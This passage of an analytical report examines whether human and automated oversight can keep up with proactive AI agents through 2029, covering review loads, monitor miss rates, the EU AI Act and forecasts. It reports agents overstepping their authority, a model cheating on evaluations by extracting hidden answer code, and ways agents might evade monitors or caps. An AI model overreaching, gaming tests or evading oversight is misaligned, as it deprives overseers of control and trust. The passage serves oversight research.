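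Proactive agents are likely to give a manager things to review in bursts, because several of them may react to the same event. If a login fix fails, one agent may propose postponing the release while another reorders the bug tracker and a third drafts an email to the client, all within a few minutes. The manager is probably busy with the failed fix, and any action already taken gets harder to undo while it waits for review.

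Two agents over two hours also keep the manager busy 93% of the time, so she can cover two at most, and not comfortably. If each check took two minutes, she would be busy 62% of the time and could cover two comfortably.

### What happens to review when output grows

Many organisations have limited the work of supervision by letting agents do only a little before a person steps in. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Interviewed teams often started with their own employees as users, because mistakes did less harm inside the organisation and people were on hand to catch them.

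In the terms of the robot model, these teams chose a short neglect time. That limits how far an agent can go wrong between checks, but more frequent checks mean each person can supervise fewer agents. The survey dates from 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common the practice is now. It does show that teams that wanted reliability more than capability deliberately chose close supervision.

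A mid-sized software firm had a different experience when, in June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the main project) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

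Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase was company-wide and may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues allowed for this, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
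| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. On these figures, for every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase.

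The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and the remaining pull requests got a quick approval or none.

It is less clear whether the lost review did any harm. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell a little. This may mean that much of the old review was unnecessary. But He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, not a slow one. They warn that these measures do not capture incidents, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain, and that the merge rate means less once software does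 most of the approving.

These measures would be even weaker for unrequested acts. Faulty code tends to break something, and somebody then reverses it. But if an agent wrongly moves a meeting, ten people may rearrange their day instead of moving it back.

The delays that queueing theory predicts also appeared. After the goal was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same developers. The company caught up by letting more work skip human review, not by reviewing faster. It was an unusually enthusiastic adopter of AI and set no limits on AI spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

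Other evidence suggests that the heaviest users of AI get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused most of it. The review rate for what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody but the author reviewed or commented on 79% of completed pull requests that people wrote with AI. Many such projects have few available reviewers, so the figure may reflect conditions in open source as much as the use of AI.

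### Oversight saturation

A manager's checks can lose most of their value without her noticing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August, calls this "oversight saturation". It describes agents that act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Automation bias and approval fatigue then weaken people's checks, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

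Reid and colleagues point out that saturation can begin long before any particular mistake gets through. It doesn't show up in the formula for review load either. If the manager's checks shrink from three minutes to 40 seconds, she is checking a smaller share of the acts, because a glance doesn't count as a check. But her load appears to have fallen by more than three-quarters, so she may conclude that she has room for more agents. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, would have looked equally productive by that measure.

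Their main remedy is to set a limit on each reviewer's load in advance and track signs that the load is too high. These include how long requests wait, how long a reviewer spends on each, how often the reviewer overrules the agent, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in another reviewer. For the product team, this could mean that unrequested work stops for the day once 40 acts are waiting for review.

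This advice is sound, but it is based on research on other kinds of automation, and the framework includes no test of the limits with people who supervise agents. It also leaves each organisation to decide how high to set the limits. A team could start by timing a few dozen checks that the manager does properly, with the links open, and treat that time as the minimum for a check.

A manager can lose skill even when the pace is comfortable, so this needs a separate remedy. Reid and colleagues suggest that people keep making some of the decisions themselves, but this takes longer than checking an agent's. Suppose the manager of two agents makes two of the day's 37 decisions herself, working from the original messages, at ten minutes each. Checking the other 35 takes 105 minutes, so her total is 125 minutes, five more than the two hours she has. A team that wants its manager to stay competent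 has to leave time for these decisions when it chooses how many agents to run.

The stakes are higher in military command. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents leave operators less time to intervene while giving them more to supervise. It concludes that the presence of an operator doesn't show that anyone is overseeing the system. Similarly, a name in the "approved by" column of a bug tracker doesn't show that anyone is overseeing the agents.

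### Checking fewer acts, chosen by risk

The case against checking every act is that most don't need it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that once agents run continuously, a supervisor's main job changes from giving commands to allocating attention among agents and their acts. The supervisor also needs rules for when an agent must stop and refer a decision to a person. These rules weigh the burden of interrupting a person against the harm the agent could do alone, much as Horvitz's threshold does.

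If 12 of the eight agents' 148 daily acts are of kinds that could do serious harm, the manager can check all 12 at four minutes each, then a random 14 of the other 136 at three minutes each. This takes 90 minutes and leaves her half an hour for busy days. Checking a random quarter of all the acts would take 111 minutes and include only three of the 12. Ranking acts by possible harm is the better use of her time here, provided that the serious acts are among the 12.

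Sorting acts by kind is fairly dependable because the team can do it in advance. Sorting them by how likely they are to be wrong is harder, and the best measurements of that come from medicine. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and gave its confidence as a percentage. The rule under test accepted answers above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a person.

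The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with a statistical margin to allow for luck.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
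| Right with review (estimate) | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence was a worse guide to when it was wrong. If the product team's agents needed checks at the same rates, and each check took three minutes, two hours would cover seven agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 or five built on GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no relationship with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

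The exact percentages depend partly on how finely each system expressed its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that was good enough sent every answer to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets rather than only at 76%.

They also assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and never had people do the reviews. Under that assumption, no arrangement could be more than 90% reliable, and to reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers to a person. Escalating a few cases was enough only at a lower target.

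Confidence was a weak guide even for the better systems. Claude Sonnet 5 was more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the 16 systems reached 71%. Suppose the manager of eight agents uses a ranking of this quality to check the most doubtful quarter of their acts. If the scores follow normal distributions, she would see about half of the overreach, compared with a quarter if she chose at random. To see 90% of it, she would need a ranking that was right about 92% of the time.

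An agent's confidence is an especially doubtful guide to whether it is overreaching, because an agent that has misunderstood its authority may be quite sure of itself. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model could have caught many of the failures they studied by reading the evidence that the agents ignored. For example, if a monitor finds a client thread that mentions Friday, that thread is a better reason to escalate a postponement than any confidence percentage the agent gives.

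Leaving 122 acts a day unchecked is also sensible only if mistakes among them are quick to fix. If 1% of the 136 lower-risk acts are overreach and each takes ten minutes to put right, the team loses about 14 minutes a day, far less than the time needed to check them all. If each took four hours, the team would lose more than five hours a day. The sorting must therefore catch harmful acts of a kind that is usually harmless. Moving a meeting, for example, is usually lower-risk, but not when the team will decide on the release at that meeting. The manager checks 14 lower-risk acts at random to find such gaps, and when she finds one, she should add that kind of act to the list she always checks.

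The acts that do reach a person must get a better check than they would in a long queue. That is plausible because the manager has more time for each one, but it isn't guaranteed. Yan's participants approved 46% of the unrequested acts referred to them.

Finally, the list has to stay short even on the worst day. If a failed release raises the number of serious acts from 12 to 30, checking them takes the full two hours and leaves the manager no time for the random sample. The team could agree beforehand that on such days the agents may suggest but not act, but this would slow the agents down when they have the most work.

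## Whether oversight will keep pace to 2029

Oversight keeps pace with agents if an accountable person can notice and reverse consequential overreach before it does serious harm. A team meets this standard if noticing the act and reversing it together take less time than the harm takes to become serious.

The product team's agent did little harm at first when it moved the release meeting at 2.31 p.m. on Wednesday. If nobody books a train for the new time until noon on Thursday, the product manager has over 21 hours to undo the change, and she passes if she reads the record at 5 p.m. on Wednesday and restores the meeting. If the agent writes a mistaken email to a client, the team passes only if somebody stops the email before the agent sends it. OpenAI failed badly over the Medicare breach, which it discovered 54 days after its agent had opened the files.

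The team has to decide what counts as consequential. An office could reasonably include any act that would take more than four hours of work to repair, or that nobody could repair. If a monitor blocks such an act, the team passes as long as the manager hears about it, because she can then correct the agent's mandate.

A team that never notices anything would look perfect on this test, so the test also needs planted cases. For example, a colleague could have the agent make a harmless but unauthorised change and set a deadline for somebody to undo it. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would have to catch about 60 planted cases in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 20. At one a week, that would take a small team over a year, so a company would do better to pool the results of many teams.

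Companies publish hardly any figures of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the use of AI in AI research, partly because existing data are mainly capability benchmarks, which don't show whether people can still oversee the work.

Whether a team passes depends largely on four things: how many actions its agents take, what share of them needs human review, how long a proper review takes, and how reliably automated monitors detect overreach. The first three determine the manager's review load, while the fourth determines how much overreach she misses even when that load is manageable.

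### How fast agents' work is growing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

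METR has struggled to measure the newest models. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

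More large companies are also using agents widely. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures count organisations, so they don't measure how many agent actions each manager has to oversee.

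At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that over 10% of the researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. By the earlier calculation, a manager who did nothing but review could fully check eight agents as busy as the product team's. The comparison is rough because research agents do different work, but someone running 16 of them is unlikely to be reading everything they do.

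Anthropic has gone furthest in using software to check its agents. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each decision for three minutes would have taken more than 300,000 full-time workers. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

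These figures show that automated monitors can work at this scale, but not how much they miss. Anthropic's check for Claude Code missed 17% of overreach in a small sample of real cases. If this monitor missed the same share and every block was justified, about 4,400 unauthorised actions would have got past it in August. The true number could be far higher or lower, and a low rate of blocking could equally result from well-behaved agents or a poor monitor.

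Growth could also speed up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping to build them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

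Most of this growth is in work that people requested. Nobody appears to publish a comparable count of unrequested acts. Their number may grow more slowly if sellers are cautious about letting agents take initiative, or faster if more products read whole channels, as Claude Tag does.

### Why longer tasks don't bring as many more acts

If agents' time horizon grows eightfold in a year, the number of acts to review won't necessarily grow as much. The time horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long the agent works or how many things it changes. Most of an agent's steps may change nothing outside the agent, as the failed run with the renamed account showed.

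People also don't always give agents the longest tasks the agents can handle. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest stretches of work nearly doubled while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

Longer tasks can reduce total review time. If an agent does 16 one-hour tasks and each takes three minutes to check, the manager spends 48 minutes. If it does one 16-hour task, she might spend 20 minutes checking the result. But that check is harder, and an early mistake has had longer to affect the later work. So longer tasks tend to increase the time per check and the damage from a missed error more than they increase the number of acts.

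### Signs of slower change

Agents finish much less real work alone than readers might infer from METR's figures. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. According to Help Net Security's account of the September edition, people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

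These rates imply that OpenAI's agents reach 50% success on tasks of no more than a few hours, well below 16 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and tasks differ and METR doesn't count help from a colleague. But real work is often messier than a test that software can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those projections implied.

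Agents are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Deciding whether a team wants its release postponed is more like designing those tests than like fixing code.

Cost may also slow the growth of agent use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day, an amount few product managers could spend. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

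However, slower progress in reliability doesn't mean less work for managers. OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Oversight would be hardest if agents became cheaper and more numerous without becoming much more reliable. OpenAI's researchers may already be close to that, since their use of agent time grew 11-fold in five months while the agents still failed to finish most of the longer tasks alone. OpenAI also warns that the success rates partly reflect which tasks people chose to delegate.

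### What happens if acts double, quadruple or grow eightfold

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a manager's agents take 40 unrequested actions a day, and she spends three minutes checking each one, which fills the two hours a day she has for review. If her review time stays fixed, the share she can check falls as the number of actions grows.

| Growth each year | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
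|---|---|---|---|
| Acts double | 80 a day, half checked | 160 a day, a quarter checked | 320 a day, an eighth checked |
| Acts quadruple | 160 a day, a quarter checked | 640 a day, 6% checked | 2,560 a day, 1.6% checked |
| Acts grow eightfold | 320 a day, an eighth checked | 2,560 a day, 1.6% checked | 20,480 a day, 0.2% checked |

She would face the eightfold case if acts grew as fast as METR's time horizon, which is unlikely for the reasons above. OpenAI's researchers have seen faster growth, but they had unusually large budgets and requested most of the work. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled in a little over a year. Growth of two to four times a year therefore seems most plausible for an office that adopts proactive agents in earnest.

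The manager can offset some of this with the changes in the next table, which shows how long each would let her keep up, starting at the end of 2026. The third row uses the earlier example, in which 12 of 148 acts were of kinds that could do serious harm and each took four minutes to check.

| Change | Growth it absorbs | If acts double | If acts quadruple | If acts grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
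| Clearer records cut each check to two minutes | 1.5 times | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| A second person gives two hours a day | 2 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| People check only acts that could do serious harm | 9 times | 38 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| A monitor settles 99 acts in every 100 | 100 times | 80 months | 40 months | 27 months |

If the number of acts doubles each year, sorting them by risk is enough until after 2029. At the end of 2029, the manager would have 26 serious acts a day to check, which would take her 104 minutes. If the number quadruples each year, the first three changes together are enough until about May 2029. After that, she also needs a monitor to settle most of the serious acts. If the number grows eightfold each year, she needs the monitor by the summer of 2028.

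A monitor can keep the manager's workload steady and still leave her team less safe as the agent acts more often. An agent that acts 40 times each working day acts about 10,000 times a year. If one act in 1,000 is consequential overreach and the monitor misses a tenth of those, one gets through each year. By the end of 2029, the same agent and monitor would let through eight a year if the number of acts doubled each year, 64 if it quadrupled and 512, or about two every working day, if it grew eightfold.

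The number stays at one only if the agents' overreach rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate falls as fast as the volume of acts grows. If acts quadruple each year, they grow 64-fold in three years, which could be offset by cutting each rate to an eighth. That may be possible, but Oh and colleagues' depth scores and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that better models won't necessarily achieve it.

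The team can also give itself more time to pass the test. For example, if calendar changes take effect only at 5 p.m., a mistake the agent makes at 9 a.m. does no harm for eight hours. The delay doesn't give reviewers more work, but it makes the agent less useful for urgent tasks.

### Who or what should do the checking

Some researchers and companies want machines to do most of the oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on automated monitors for their own agents, and the case for these monitors is strong where agents take too many actions for people to review. Monitors also don't tire, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed.

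*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) reaches a similar position from law. It argues that agents act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to direct. It proposes "judgment written in advance", in which that person sets legal rules that software applies to every act before it happens, much as an investor sets prices at which to buy and sell shares. Only cases that the rules don't settle go to the person.

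The rules also limit how many cases the person receives. If the agents refer too many, the software narrows what they may do or brings in a second approver. The software can learn from the person's past decisions, but may use this only to restrict the agents. The limit applies to a whole group of agents, so an agent can't get round it by creating copies of itself.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that rules don't constrain anything their writers forgot. For example, an agent that runs an online shop could stay under its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them about prices. They also acknowledge that the system can't make the person consider a referred case carefully. They plan to test parts of the design by simulation. The closest evidence so far is Yan's discouraging result for rules set in advance, although most of those rules only postponed the decision.

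The paper also explains why using several monitors may be less safe than it looks. Three monitors that each miss 10% of overreach would together miss only one case in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. If all three use the same model and share a blind spot, they could miss nearly one in ten. Blycha and colleagues therefore want the checks to draw on different models, kinds of rule and organisations.

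Mitchell and colleagues put more hope in restoring human judgement through better design. The best argument for this is that people have information that a monitor lacks, such as the product manager's promise to a customer. People also seem to want to decide what the work is for. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

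Better design can let a manager oversee many more acts. Suppose each plan covers 20 acts and takes five minutes to review. At 320 acts a day, the manager spends 80 minutes reading 16 plans. At 2,560 acts a day, she has 128 plans, which take more than ten hours. Design alone might therefore be enough if acts double each year, but not if they quadruple. The Decoder reports that checking code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so human review is already a constraint there.

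A third approach is to cap what agents may do. Reid and colleagues favour this when reviewers are overloaded, and many of Pan and colleagues' teams already do it. A cap directly controls the number of acts, and it works even if nobody knows how much the monitor misses. But it can also block useful work. If the agents could usefully take 2,560 acts a day and the team allows 40, it gives up over 98% of them. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, so a strict cap could also push some work out of the manager's sight.

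Some people want to limit AI development itself. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown, and that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. A slowdown would give monitors time to improve, but it wouldn't remove the agents that companies already use.

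Much of this disagreement is about how often automated monitors miss serious overreach by agents in ordinary work. If the miss rate falls as quickly as the number of acts rises, machines can do most of the checking. Until someone shows that it does, a team has good reason to rely on monitors only for acts it can undo, leave decisions about purpose to people, and cap or forbid irreversible acts.

### What the law will require

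The European Union's AI Act will make some human oversight compulsory. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A postponement in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

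Most of what the product team's agent does falls outside these rules, because moving a meeting isn't a high-risk use. But the high-risk list includes systems intended to assign work based on people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. If the product manager had the agent assign bugs based on how quickly each engineer had fixed earlier ones, the rules might apply. Her company could also take on the developer's duties if the seller had never intended the agent for that use.

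Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many actions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each check. A company could appoint a well-trained overseer, give her a stop button and send her 2,560 actions a day. A regulator could argue that she can't oversee them effectively, and the article's reference to automation bias would support that argument. No court has ruled on the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

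Ordinary law already applies to agents, so managers can't wait for the AI Act before overseeing them. Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation can't excuse harm by calling its agent unpredictable, since published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the case reaches judgment, it could clarify how much monitoring a developer owes the public.

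Withdrawing an agent's permission may not end the company's responsibility either. Under common law, a company that has presented someone as authorised to act for it can remain bound to a customer who hasn't heard that the authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues apply this rule to AI agents. If the product team lets its agent agree delivery dates with a client and later withdraws that permission, it should tell the client at once. Otherwise the client might be entitled to rely on a date the agent offers afterwards.

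### Forecasts for 2027 and 2029

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement.

1. **By 31 December 2027, a McKinsey survey finds that at least half of large organisations are scaling AI agents: 60%.** Another rise of 13 percentage points would take the share to 53%. That leaves little room for error, because a sample of about 600 can be off by four points and costs may slow adoption. The forecast is void if McKinsey drops or substantially changes the question.

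2. **By 31 December 2027, Anthropic or OpenAI publishes a miss rate for a monitor that watches its own internal agents, with the number of cases tested: 55%.** Both companies already publish related figures, and Anthropic plans to update its metrics regularly and admit outside evaluators. But a high miss rate would be embarrassing, and the details could help an agent or an attacker to evade the monitor.

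3. **By 31 December 2029, a court or public authority documents a case in which an AI agent caused at least $10 million of losses outside the company running it, nobody had directed it to do the harmful act, and no accountable person noticed for at least a day: 65%.** OpenAI was slow to discover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, and agents will be far more numerous by 2029. The main reasons for doubt are that most overreach is minor and that losses of this size are hard to prove.

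4. **By 31 December 2029, an authority in the EU publicly penalises an organisation for inadequate human oversight of a high-risk AI system under Article 14 or 26: 35%.** Authorities will have had only 25 months at most, and new regulators usually start slowly. The EU has also postponed these duties once and could do so again.

5. **If an independent test by 31 December 2029 plants consequential overreach in at least 20 organisations that use proactive agents, the median organisation notices and reverses at least 90% of it before the deadline: 25%.** Reviewers miss a lot even at today's volumes, and monitors would have to improve very quickly to compensate. The probability would be about 50% if every planted act stayed reversible for a full day, because monitors and the people affected would then have more time to find it.
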